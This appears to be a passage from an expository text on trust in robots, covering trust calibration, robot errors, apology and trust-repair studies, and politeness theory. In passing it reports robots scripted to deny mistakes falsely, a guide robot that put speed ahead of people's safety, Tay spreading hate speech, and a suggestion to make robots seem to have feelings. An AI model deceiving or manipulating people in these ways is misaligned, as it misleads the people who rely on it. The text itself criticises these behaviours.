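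Another reply is that when people trust a robot, they are trusting the people behind it. If a hospital promises patients that its robot does not record them, and it does, the hospital has broken its promise. If the robot has a hidden second camera, as in John Danaher's example, it may be odd to say that the robot betrayed the patient, but not that whoever installed the camera did. On this view, moral trust is still possible, but it is placed in parties who can deserve it. However, a patient may not know who they are. The manufacturer, the software supplier and the hospital may each have made one decision that seemed harmless, which makes it hard to say whose goodwill she was counting on.

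People may still feel betrayed by the robot itself. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, suggest this may have happened in experiments where a robot first built rapport and then asked for personal information. If so, designers have to deal with that feeling. But people can also feel betrayed by the weather, so the feeling is not an answer to Baier.

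The thin sense of trust is enough when a nurse wants to know whether the robot will deliver the medicines. When the questions are about honesty, privacy or whose interests the robot serves, the nurse should consider the hospital and the manufacturer, however sincere the robot sounds.

### Calibration

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a robot matches the robot's trustworthiness. Too much trust leads to misuse, in which people accept whatever the robot tells them, and too little leads to disuse, in which they turn down good help.

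Suppose the hospital robot also guides people, and finds the right route 70 per cent of the time. A nurse who has worked in the building for years finds it 85 per cent of the time. Over 200 trips, she would go wrong 30 times if she always followed her own judgement and 60 times if she always followed the robot, however pleasant it was.

The nurse need not ignore the robot, though. If there are only two possible routes and the two make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 64 per cent of trips and be right on 93 per cent of those. When they disagree, she will be right 71 per cent of the time, so she should still take the route she chose, but the disagreement is a good reason to check the sign on the wall.

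The average may also hide where the robot is good. Suppose it is right 95 per cent of the time in ordinary corridors, which make up two thirds of its trips, and 20 per cent of the time near building works, which make up the rest. Its average is still 70 per cent. If the nurse is right 85 per cent of the time everywhere, she should follow the robot in the ordinary corridors and overrule it near the works. She will then be right on about 92 per cent of trips, more than either could manage alone. To do this she has to know where the robot fails, which she can't learn from a general feeling of trust or distrust.

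A nurse may not learn from experience whether a robot is reliable, at least not quickly. If a robot takes one load in fifty to the wrong ward on average, about 36 per cent of nurses who each send fifty loads will never see it fail. They could reasonably but wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

A study that measures only trust cannot show whether a robot's design has helped, because people may trust a robot that performs badly. In Kalluri's computer simulation, trust was highest in the scenario where simulated people worked with an unreliable robot, although only 33.4 per cent of tasks succeeded. Simulated people follow the rules a programmer gives them, so this result illustrates the problem but is not evidence about nurses.

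### What makes people trust a robot

*Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), a meta-analysis by Peter Hancock and colleagues, covers 69 studies and 7,769 people, according to Kalluri. It sorts the influences on trust into those that come from the robot, the person and the context. The robot's performance predicted trust best. Kalluri gives its correlation with trust as 0.60, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The robot's other attributes, such as how humanlike or transparent it is, had a correlation of 0.45. No factor related to the person, the team or the task had a correlation above 0.27.

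The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because Kalluri elsewhere describes the same meta-analysis as covering 142 studies and 7,458 people. The ranking of the factors is better supported, since *Between Fear and Trust* (2022) also reports that the robot's attributes and performance influenced trust more strongly than human factors did, though personality, culture, expertise and comfort with robots still significantly affected it.

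*Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* reports that an earlier analysis by Hancock's group found no significant link between trust and factors such as a person's prior experience or personality, whereas the 2021 analysis found that satisfaction with the interaction was a significant factor. The satisfaction result is of limited use to designers, because trusting a robot probably makes people more satisfied with it, and a correlation cannot show which came first.

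McKenna and colleagues examined what people stood to lose in experiments on trust in robots and other agents. They found 21 experiments, published between January 2011 and June 2020, that reported enough data. Each compared people's trust in two versions of a robot or other agent, or in a robot and something else, such as a tablet. After they removed four extreme results, the average effect was 0.33 standard deviations. This means that a typical person in the condition meant to raise trust trusted the robot more than about 63 per cent of people in the other condition did. The effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie between -0.12 and 0.78, so a change meant to raise trust may well have no effect or lower it slightly.

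They then divided the experiments by the kind of vulnerability involved:

| What the person risks | Example from the experiments | Average effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The robot may do the task badly | Sharing control of a drone | 0.49 |
| The robot may misuse personal information | Telling a therapy agent about one's drinking | 0.26 |
| The person may lose money | Investing with a robot in a trust game | 0.26 |
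| A large, heavy robot is close by | Sorting recycling with a robot | 0.13 |

Only the first effect was clearly different from zero. McKenna and colleagues conclude that designers should focus on improving robots' performance where users are unsure how reliable the robot is. But they found no significant difference between the four categories (p = 0.53). An effect can be clearly different from zero without being reliably different from the others, especially when there are few studies. The estimate for heavy robots is based on three results and excludes two strongly negative ones that the team removed as extreme.

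The first category also doesn't translate directly into design advice. People in these experiments depended on the robot's performance, but the experimenters often changed something else, such as its voice, its gaze or what it said. One experiment compared a robot that made neutral comments with one that admitted weaknesses. Such changes may raise trust most when people are unsure whether the robot is competent. That would be a little worrying, because misleading charm would do the most harm in those cases. The averages in the table can't settle this, because they don't measure whether an increase in trust was justified.

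### Following a robot that has failed

If people calibrated well, a visible mistake would make them more careful. Two well-known experiments suggest that it often doesn't.

In 2015, Maha Salem and colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire invited 40 people to a house where a home companion robot received them. The robot worked properly for half of them and made obvious errors for the other half. The robot then asked participants in both groups to do odd things, such as throw away someone else's unopened post or pour orange juice on a pot plant. People who had met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, yet they were about as likely to do what it asked as people who had met the working one. Whether people complied depended more on the kind of request, in particular whether they could undo the result.

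The following year, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology simulated a fire. Each of 26 participants followed a robot, marked as an emergency guide, to a meeting room. The robot led half of them into the wrong room first. While each participant worked behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they found the robot pointing towards an exit they had not used before. They could have left the way they had come in, but all 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it go to the wrong room. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people did not leave the way they had come in.

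Both experiments show somewhat less credulity than they seem to. Getting lost on the way to a meeting room is only weak evidence that a robot does not know the fire exits, and the words "emergency guide" suggest that someone in charge of the building has checked that it does. Participants may also have trusted the university to keep them safe, and Salem's participants may have poured the juice because they assumed that the researchers wanted them to. In both cases, some of the apparent trust in the robot may be trust in the people behind it. This makes the reply to Baier a practical problem, because people can trust a confident robot on account of an institution that never checked its advice.

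Salem's results also show a difference between trust and reliance. Participants trusted the faulty robot less on the questionnaire, but their compliance did not fall to match. A hospital that found in a survey that its nurses distrusted the robot could therefore be badly wrong to conclude that they were checking its deliveries. With only forty participants, the study could have missed a modest effect on compliance, though it did detect the larger drop in trust ratings.

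### Errors by an expressive robot

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, found that errors can reduce a robot's influence. They had people talk face to face with Pepper and make decisions with it, and measured trust in several ways at once. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, the participants were 50 healthy men, and a hidden operator controlled the robot from a script. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh". The rest met one that spoke the same script but stayed still.

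Each participant had three sessions with the robot Pepper. Each session began with four minutes of small talk on topics such as travel or music. The participant then imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three objects. Pepper argued for one he had not chosen. Finally, he ranked five paintings, listened to Pepper's criticism and could change the order. In the first two sessions, Pepper made sense. In the third, it interrupted, wandered off the subject, asked him to repeat himself and defended its choices with bad logic.

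The researchers asked participants how much they trusted the robot and counted how often participants changed a decision to match its suggestion. They also tracked activity in the front of the brain with a wearable near-infrared sensor and took saliva samples to measure oxytocin, a hormone linked to bonding between people. When the errors began, reported trust fell sharply for both versions of the robot, and its influence on decisions fell by more than half.

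Accounts differ slightly on what the expressive behaviour added. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. The researchers' own article for general readers, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. It says that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. With the expressive robot, activity rose in regions that people use to think about other minds. Men with more oxytocin during its errors trusted it less and took its advice less often. The researchers interpret the hormone here as a sign of vigilance rather than affection.

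This chain from brain to hormone to trust to behaviour came from exploratory analyses, which look for patterns the researchers had not set out to test, so it needs repeating. The analyses also don't show that one step caused the next. Because the errors came in the third session, boredom may explain some of the fall in influence, although the paper reports small effects in the same direction in checks that varied the order. All the participants were men, and the robot was not autonomous. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that researchers rarely examine how trust forms with a fully autonomous robot, whose failures would be less tidy than scripted ones.

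The fall in trust and influence is better supported than the claim about oxytocin, and it fits the meta-analyses, which found that performance matters most and that charm does not make up for poor performance. It fits less well with the people who followed a lost robot into the smoke, possibly because the two robots made different kinds of error. Pepper's faults were in the arguments it used to persuade people, so they could hear that the advice was bad. Robinette's robot had failed at a different task, and its new advice looked plausible to someone in a hurry. People may be reasonably good at rejecting obviously bad advice, but much worse at using a robot's past record to judge advice they cannot check. No experiment here compared the two situations directly, but the difference matters in a hospital, where a nurse usually cannot tell by looking at a robot whether it is about to go to the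 wrong ward.

The order in which people see good and bad performance may matter. For his dissertation, *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, Topoglu (2026) had people team up with a robot on four consecutive days. Those who started with an error-prone version reported more rapport with the version that performed well when they switched to it. A robot's reputation on a hospital ward could therefore depend partly on which robot the ward had before.

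### Warranted trust

Warranted trust, in which people rely on a robot only for what it does well, is a better design target than more trust. If a hospital gets its nurses to trust a robot more, those who know the routes better than the robot does will take more wrong turns. Ewart de Visser, one of the researchers on the Pepper study, likewise argues that trust in teams of people and robots "must be calibrated rather than simply maximized".

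Designers sometimes need to raise trust in a robot. If nurses keep checking a robot with a clean record, a notice on it showing its error rate for the past year might persuade them to stop. At other times designers should lower trust. A robot whose map is out of date near building works should tell people so before they follow it, even if that makes it seem less capable. The warning should come early because restoring trust after a mistake is a separate problem, and because people who have never seen the robot fail may need the warning most.

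To test such a design, researchers would have to vary the robot's actual reliability and see whether people follow it more when it is right than when it is wrong. A robot passes if nurses stop checking the deliveries it gets right and keep checking the ones it gets wrong, regardless of how much trust they report on a questionnaire.

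## Robot apologies

Suppose a hospital robot leaves a patient's lunch on the wrong ward. The patient eats forty minutes late, and the nurse who had to ring the kitchen wonders whether to check the robot's trays from now on. Researchers in human-robot interaction call such a mistake a trust violation, and the robot's attempt to win back trust a trust repair. Apologies are the kind of repair they have tried most.

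### The parts of an apology

In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) treat an apology as an exchange in which an offender acknowledges and renounces an offence to the person who suffered it. They drew on research on human apologies to list twelve parts that an apology may contain. Their example is a café server who spills coffee on a customer's book while looking at a phone. The table below gives a complete apology from the robot for the lost lunch and marks which parts the robot could back up.

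| Part | What the robot says or does | Can it back this up? |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | "I'm sorry." | There is nothing to back up yet |
| Responsibility | "It was my fault." | No, the hospital or the maker has to answer for it |
| Affirmation | "Mr Hill's lunch went to the wrong ward, and he has waited forty minutes." | Yes, if it logs its deliveries |
| Explanation | "I misread the label on the tray." | Only if it can diagnose its own fault |
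| Moral admission | "That was careless of me." | No, it cannot choose to take care |
| Regret | "I feel terrible about it." | No |
| Reform | "I will read every label twice from now on." | Only if someone changes its software |
| Repair | "A new tray will be here at 12.40." | Yes, if it can order one from the kitchen |
| Petition | "Please forgive me." | Hardly, since forgiveness changes nothing for it |
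| Dialogue | It lets the nurse reply and answers her | Only if it understands speech |
| Engagement | It asks after Mr Hill in a worried tone | It can ask, but the worry is only a display |
| Demonstration | The new tray comes, and later trays go to the right ward | Yes, and the nurse can check |

If the robot said only what it could always back up, it would say something like "Mr Hill's lunch went to the wrong ward. A new tray will be here at 12.40." This is useful, but most people would call it a notice rather than an apology.

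Harland and colleagues sort the effects of an apology into three functions. The affective function is to comfort the victim by showing that someone understands the harm and cares about it. The regulatory function is to restore the offender's standing by showing that the offender knows the rule and means to keep it. The informative function is to tell the victim what went wrong and what to expect, so that the victim can adjust how far to trust the offender. The bare notice keeps much of the informative function and loses most of the other two. The informative function is the right one to keep for a nurse deciding whether to check the next tray, but it may not be for Mr Hill, who is hungry and feels forgotten.

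### Excuses, denials, explanations and promises

Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, describes an apology as admitting that one did something, that it was wrong and that one is responsible for it. Someone who holds back one of these admissions is giving a different kind of account:

- **Excuse**, which admits the act but not the responsibility: "I took the tray to the wrong ward, but the kitchen had mislabelled it."
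- **Justification**, which admits the act but not that it was wrong: "I took it to the next ward because your lift was broken and the food was getting cold."
- **Denial**, which does not admit the act: "I took the tray to the right ward. Someone must have moved it."

"I'm sorry you had to wait" is none of these. It expresses sympathy and admits nothing.

An explanation gives a cause, so it can form part of an apology, an excuse or a justification. A promise concerns the future and need not admit anything about the past. Researchers in human-robot interaction nevertheless tend to test apologies, denials, explanations and promises as rival strategies. According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023), researchers think that apologies lead people to forgive, promises lead them to forget, explanations inform them and denials misinform them.

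The labels "explanation" and "apology" can mislead, because the robots in these experiments often say only one sentence. *Robots who goof*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes a 2021 experiment with 164 people in which the robot's whole explanation for fetching the wrong box was "I see that was the wrong serial number". This acknowledges the mistake but gives no cause. The apology was "I'm sorry I got the wrong box", which has at most two or three of the twelve parts. A poor result for "apology" in such an experiment therefore shows only that a very short apology worked poorly.

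### Whether a robot can apologise

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that chatbots cannot really apologise. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a serious apology, the speaker takes responsibility for a wrong and commits to doing better.
2. To do this, the speaker needs intentions and beliefs about itself. It also needs the standing of a moral agent, one that can answer for its conduct and decide to change it.
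3. Chatbots have neither these attitudes nor this standing.

Therefore, a chatbot can offer only a rote apology, however heartfelt its words look.

A rote apology is a general-purpose formula, such as the recording that apologises to people on hold with their bank. At the other extreme is what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, which has twelve features. Among other things, the speaker gets the facts right, is the right party to accept the blame, shares the moral principle that the offence broke, feels sorrow or guilt, and resists every later temptation to repeat the offence. A chatbot lacks most of these features. But Smith meant the list as an ideal, and many genuine apologies between people fall short of it. Magnus and colleagues concede that the list shows only that chatbots cannot make the weightiest apologies, so their stronger conclusion depends on their claims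 about attitudes and standing.

On attitudes, they point out that a chatbot writes "I" because it was trained on text in which people write "I". Repeating other people's first-person sentences does not give it beliefs about itself, just as hearing someone say "I am angry" does not make a listener believe that they themselves are angry. On standing, they argue that people who accept an apology treat the other party as accountable and able to change on purpose. Chatbots also tend to apologise to anyone who complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. In October 2024, someone told Microsoft's Copilot at the start of a conversation that a wrong answer on an earlier day had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" before asking what the topic had been.

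Some philosophers would dispute the claim about attitudes. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne argued in 2024 that the models behind advanced chatbots probably have representations at least somewhat like beliefs. Magnus and colleagues doubt this, and reply that beliefs about the world would not be enough anyway, since an apology needs beliefs about oneself. Unlike the chatbots they discuss, a delivery robot can keep a log of where it has been. The log is probably not a belief the robot has about itself, but it lets the robot apologise only when it has made a mistake, which Copilot could not do.

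On one view, people can treat a chatbot's statements as assertions without believing that they are, just as people use Orion's belt to find a star without believing that there is a hunter in the sky. The pretence is useful because it directs them to facts. Magnus and colleagues think that pretending a chatbot is sorry is useless by comparison, because people learn from it only about an imaginary chatbot. They make an exception for a system that apologised more for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none. The hospital robot could be such a system. If it apologises only when its log records a wrong delivery, the nurse can infer from the apology that there is a tray to look for.

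The argument therefore applies to robots too, but it rules out only serious apologies. Moving around and keeping a delivery log do not make a robot able to feel regret or give it the standing to take blame, so it cannot apologize seriously. It can still make a rote apology, which is enough for most incidents in a corridor. People who brush past each other say sorry without feeling guilty, and nobody minds. But if the robot takes one patient's insulin to another, a rote apology would be an insult, and a person should make a serious one.

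### Who takes the blame

Kureha also thinks that robots lack regret, but does not think this settles whether designers may make them apologise. The greater worry is that people will blame the wrong party:

1. To apologise is to accept responsibility.
2. Today's robots cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. When a robot apologises, people come to hold it responsible.
4. If they do, the people and organisations behind the robot look less responsible than they are, and this causes harm.

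Therefore, designers should not make robots apologise.

In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay spread hate speech after a malicious user encouraged it to. Microsoft apologised and admitted that it had not tested the system well enough against such abuse. If Tay had apologised instead, the company's part in the failure would have been harder to see. Kureha also takes an example from Borenstein, Howard and Wagner (2017), who imagined a robot that injures a child, apologises and promises to improve. The child may then trust the robot even though nobody has fixed it. Kureha argues that having the robot send an error report to its developers would not solve this, because the child cannot tell whether anyone has acted on it.

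Kureha doesn't have enough evidence for the claim that an apology makes people hold the robot responsible. Studies have found that people assign some responsibility to robots, though less than to humans. Kureha also cites Erica, an android from Hiroshi Ishiguro's laboratory. In 2019 its designers had it apologise for mishearing someone, so that it would seem to share responsibility for the breakdown. If the trouble continued, it asked the person to speak more clearly. None of this shows whether an apology takes blame away from a company. To find out, researchers would have to ask people how much they blame the maker when its robot has apologised and when it has not.

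Kureha considers the reply that people treat a robot's apology as fiction, which resembles Clark and Fischer's view that people treat robots as depictions. On this view, a nurse who says "never mind" to the robot is playing along and has not concluded that it is to blame. Kureha answers with a 2007 study of how people perceive minds, which found that people resist the idea that robots have experiences, but not the idea that they have agency, the capacity associated with responsibility. A nurse could therefore regard the robot's sorrow as make-believe and still blame it for the tray. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people treat the whole exchange as fiction, but it shows only that people readily blame robots, and they could blame both the robot and the hospital.

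In the end, Kureha permits some robot apologies. When Erica mishears someone, nobody behind the robot has done anything seriously wrong, so there is little blame to misplace. People also apologise for things that are not their fault, and some agencies hire out staff to apologise on a client's behalf, so holding robots to a stricter rule would be unfair. Whether an apology is acceptable depends on how badly the people behind the robot behaved and how firmly the listener believes that the robot is to blame, so small children call for more caution. But Kureha warns that if people already apologise too much over trifles, robots that copy them will reinforce the habit.

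By this standard, the hospital robot may say sorry for blocking a doorway. If it takes medicine to the wrong patient, the hospital should apologise, and the robot should report what happened and whom to call. Kureha sees no clear reason for a robot to join in when a human apologises, but one reason is that the robot is on the ward when the mistake comes to light, while the manager is usually elsewhere.

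### How well repairs work

In 2025, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert at the University of Michigan combined 22 experiments, with 3,763 participants, that compared robots' attempts to repair trust with no attempt. The attempts helped, and apologies and explanations helped most, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

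A small average effect can mean that repairs never do much, or that they work in some conditions and fail in others. Earlier results suggest that conditions matter. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) reviewed the literature and counted three studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not. Repairs still succeed in individual experiments. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), justifications, promises and denials all worked in a game where the researchers measured both what people did and what they said.

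Apologies seem to work less well the more often a robot has already failed. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and tried to repair trust after each. By the third mistake, none of its strategies (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) fully restored its trustworthiness. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews the field and likewise concludes that verbal repairs become less effective as violations accumulate.

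*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites one study in which a robot's promise raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which trust fell further after a broken promise than when the robot had said nothing. The two results are compatible because a promise raises trust before the next delivery, and the robot loses more than that gain if the delivery also goes wrong.

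### Apologies and perceived feelings

Another condition is how much of a mind people think the robot has. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, had 400 people work online with a robot in a virtual warehouse. Before the task, participants rated how capable the robot was of feeling things and of planning and acting on purpose. The robot then picked ten boxes, and the participant checked each serial number before approving or rejecting the box. For 80 participants the robot made no errors. For the rest it picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth turns, and then apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or said nothing, with 80 people in each group.

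Apologies protected people's trust better the more they thought the robot could feel. The pattern was similar for denials but not promises. The degree to which people thought the robot could act on purpose made no difference. Among people who thought the robot could feel a good deal, apologies and denials kept working after repeated mistakes, which conflicts with the experiment on 240 people.

The result is firmer for apologies than for denials, because the pattern for denials did not differ reliably from the pattern among people whose robot said nothing (p = 0.15). The researchers also measured people's beliefs about the robot rather than assigning them, so those who credit robots with feelings may simply be more forgiving. *Would You Trust Me Now? (2025)* gives some support to that explanation, since it found that generally more trusting people were more receptive to a robot's apologies.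 It also found that denials caused more discomfort than apologies or compensation.

Esterwood and Robert suggest that designers could make apologies more effective by encouraging people to think robots can feel, for instance by making the robots act friendlier, but they acknowledge that this may be deceptive. This is a serious problem because, if robots feel nothing, the apologies worked best on the people who were most mistaken about the robot's ability to feel.

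### Putting the mistake right

Okada, Kimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Two is better than one*, showed 168 people in Japan videos of the humanoid robot Pepper dropping a customer's ice cream. In both versions, the robot apologised, bowed, offered a new ice cream and waived the bill. In one, a second Pepper came in and bowed too. Participants preferred the apology from two robots, and rated the first robot as more competent and more ethical when the second joined in the apology.

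This is a little odd, because the second robot had not dropped anything and its bow did not make the first robot any better at holding a cone. The researchers suggest that a second robot makes the apology seem to take more effort and so more sincere, or that viewers saw the second robot as helping a colleague. Each participant also watched both versions, which made the difference easy to notice. When asked for suggestions, participants wrote 62 sentences asking for deeper bows and 40 proposing that a robot wipe up the spill.

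The team then showed 430 other people three versions in which the second robot apologised, fetched a broom and dustpan, or did both. Doing both scored highest for forgiveness and competence, but the differences were very small. Fetching the broom alone was no better than apologising alone, so the apology seems to have added something to the practical help.

*A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (Nagy et al., 2025) reports an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly broke people's trust during a shared task and sent a repair message each time. Compensation was the most effective repair. It increased people's trust and their willingness to work with the robot again, and it reduced their discomfort. Moral violations damaged moral trust and willingness to work with the robot again more than failures of competence did. For the hospital robot, bringing the new tray at 12.40 would probably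 do more to restore trust than a better-worded apology.

Tabatabaei and colleagues tested repairs with a physical robot. Each of 54 people solved six tangram puzzles with TIAGo, a one-armed robot, which failed in three of them. It froze for fifteen seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or missed a piece and carried on as if it were holding it. Afterwards it did one of three things:

- It carried on and said nothing.
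- It said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the participant to fix whatever needed fixing.
- It named the fault, apologised and, if there was anything to fix, fixed it.

When the robot misplaced or missed a piece, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the failure than if it said nothing. A vague acknowledgement worked about as well as an exact one. When the robot only froze, acknowledging it made no reliable difference, and some participants took the pause for thinking time. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that drawing attention to the pause may lower trust, but the differences they measured were not significant.

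Both acknowledgements included an apology, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of saying sorry from that of noticing the error. Participants' comments suggest that noticing mattered a good deal. When the robot said nothing, some did not know whether to step in, and one began to doubt their own reading of the puzzle after the robot misplaced a piece. By acknowledging the error, the robot told them whose mistake it was and what to do next, which is the informative function of an apology.

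### Errors and choices

An honest account of a failure can also lower trust. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) sent 44 students on simulated military missions behind a virtual guide, which was a robot for half of them and a human soldier for the rest. An explosive went off just ahead of them. In one mission, the guide then admitted an error, saying that its sensor had been too weak for it to advise them correctly. In the other, it said that it had knowingly taken a dangerous route because it was the quickest and they were losing time. Participants rated the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5.

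| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the guide admitted an error, people judged it nearly as benevolent as they had at the start. After it defended a choice, they judged it less benevolent than they had right after the explosion. The pattern was the same for the robot and the human. Because every participant heard an explanation, some of the recovery may have come from a few more minutes of safe walking, but that would not account for the difference between the two explanations.

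In Kureha's terms, the guide that defended its choice gave a justification. The other guide admitted fault without saying sorry. Kox and colleagues think this admission may have turned its explanation into an apology.

Justifications can help a robot regain trust. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that refused to come when they called. The robot told half of them "I'm busy" and the other half that it had to help someone evacuate first. Trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from about 8 to between 4 and 5 in both groups. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 7.9 among those told about the evacuation and 6.2 among those told only "I'm busy".

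A longer questionnaire gave weaker support, since trust fell by about six points in both groups. "I'm busy" is also rather rude, so some of the difference may be due to manners. Still, the contrast with the military guide makes sense. The firefighting robot's good reason gave people grounds to think well of it once their annoyance had passed, whereas the guide's reason was that it had put speed before their safety.

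### When to apologise

In Webb and colleagues' game, the explanation came during the refusal and did not reduce the immediate drop in trust. Its benefit appeared only later, so a researcher who measured trust right after the explanation would have concluded that it had failed.

A robot may also repair trust better if it waits to apologise. In a 2015 study cited by Rezaei Khavas, Paul Robinette and colleagues tested apologies, promises and extra information in a virtual office evacuation. All three could repair trust when the robot offered them as it asked people to trust it again, but not immediately after the mistake. On the ward, the robot would apologise for Monday's lunch when it next asks the nurse to load a tray. But if the robot has a fault, an apology at that moment could also do the most harm, because the nurse is about to decide whether to rely on it.

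A robot must give the informative part of an apology immediately, even if it would gain more trust by waiting until the next day. Mr Hill's nurse needs to know at once that his lunch is on another ward.

### Repairing trust in an unreliable robot

In Esterwood and Robert's warehouse study, the error-prone robot picked the wrong box three times in ten, whatever it said afterwards. When it denied a mistake, the denial was false, and when it promised after the third box to do better, it made the same mistake twice more. Participants gained a point for each box they judged correctly and lost one for each they got wrong. Someone who checked every serial number could score ten, while someone persuaded by the apologies to approve every box would have scored four, with seven right and three wrong. Fully restoring participants' trust would therefore have made them do worse at the task.

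If a robot is no more reliable after its apology than before, people are right to stay wary of it, and a larger effect in the meta-analysis would mean more misplaced trust. The small effect is therefore not necessarily a sign that researchers need a new approach to trust repair, as Esterwood takes it to be.

Repairing trust in a robot is a success when people trust it less than it deserves. The firefighting robot had refused for a good reason, so people were right to trust it again. If technicians have replaced the scanner that misread the tray labels, the robot can truthfully say so to the nurses who still check every tray. By the same standard, the military guide's account of its choice was a success even though it lowered trust, because participants learned that the guide would put speed ahead of their safety and adjusted their opinion of it.

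If the scanner is still broken, the hospital robot might say, "Sorry, I brought the wrong tray. A new one will be here at 12.40. I have made this mistake four times this month, so please check my labels until the technicians fix the scanner." A researcher who measured only trust would probably record this as a failed apology, even if it kept the next patient from getting the wrong meal.

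## Politeness in requests, advice and refusals

A hospital robot that takes every tray to the right ward can still annoy staff by ordering a nurse to open a door or telling a porter that he has loaded it badly. People use politeness to make such requests and criticisms without giving offence. Human-robot interaction (HRI) researchers have tested whether the same wording works for a robot, and found that some of it does and some backfires.

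### Face-threatening acts

In *Politeness* (1987), the linguists Brown and Levinson explain polite language by people's concern for face, or public self-image. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. An utterance that threatens either is a face-threatening act. Ordering a nurse to open a door threatens her negative face because she has to stop what she is doing, and criticizing a porter's loading threatens his positive face.

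A speaker can handle a face-threatening act in five ways. Suppose an empty bed is blocking the corridor and the robot needs someone to clear it:

- **Bald on record**, which states the demand outright: "Move the bed."
- **Positive politeness**, which appeals to the hearer's wish to be liked: "Morning, Sam. Let's shift this bed so the ward gets its lunch."
- **Negative politeness**, which admits the imposition and leaves room to decline: "I'm sorry to interrupt. Would you be able to move the bed?"
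- **Off record**, which only hints: "These lunches are getting cold."
- **Silence**, in which the speaker gives up on the request and, in this case, waits or finds another route.

The more cautious politeness strategies are also less clear. A surgeon who hears that the lunches are getting cold might agree without realizing that she is being asked to move. In an emergency, people shout instead of being polite, and nobody takes offense.

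### The weight of a request

According to Brown and Levinson, speakers choose a strategy by judging how threatening the act is. They express this as a sum:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the act, D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition, which varies with situation and culture. The heavier the act, the further down the list the speaker should go. The theory has no units, so the numbers below, on a scale from 0 to 10, are only illustrative.

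| Hearer | D | P | R | W | A suitable request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A porter who works with the robot every day | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | "Morning, Sam. Can you help me get past this bed?" |
| A surgeon who has never met it | 8 | 8 | 3 | 19 | "Excuse me, Doctor. I'm sorry to interrupt, but would you be able to clear the corridor?" |

The bed is equally heavy for both, so the difference comes entirely from the relationship. If the surgeon were on her way to an emergency, R might rise to 9 and W to 25, and the robot should probably say nothing and wait.

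The values for social distance (D) and power (P) may differ between a robot and a human porter. In *Perception of Power and Distance in Human-Human and Human-Robot Role-Based Relations*, Lumer and Buschmeier (2022) had 88 German speakers rate fictional relationships. Half rated pairs of people, such as two colleagues, and half rated a person and a robot, in similar roles where possible. Overall, participants thought people had more power over a robot than over a human in the same role, and were more distant from it. The differences were clear for colleagues and long-standing assistants, though not always on both measures. By Brown and Levinson's formula, a robot should therefore be more polite to the surgeon than a human porter would be. Public roles were the exception. Participants rated a robot parking inspector as having about as much power as a human one, so a robot that checks visitors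 at the hospital entrance could perhaps be as blunt as a human guard.

The formula is also a poor guide to which kind of politeness to use, though it gives a rough idea of how much. Asking a familiar porter to work through his lunch break might score 2 + 2 + 8, and asking an unknown porter the way to the lift might score 8 + 2 + 2. Both total 12, but the first request should acknowledge the favour, while the second needs only an "excuse me".

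### Friendliness, deference and formality

An earlier version of the theory, Brown and Levinson's *Universals in language usage* (1978), defines politeness broadly enough to include both "polite friendliness and polite formality". Friendliness and formality can each be a means of being polite, but a robot can use either without being polite. For example, "Shift yourself, mate" is friendly but still an order, and "Access denied" is formal but rather rude. Deference, which means treating the hearer as higher in rank, is also distinct from politeness, since a robot could call a surgeon "Doctor" in every sentence while blocking her way.

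These distinctions matter to a designer told to make a robot "more polite", because the robot could end up chattier, humbler or stiffer, and people respond differently to each.

### The dispute over face

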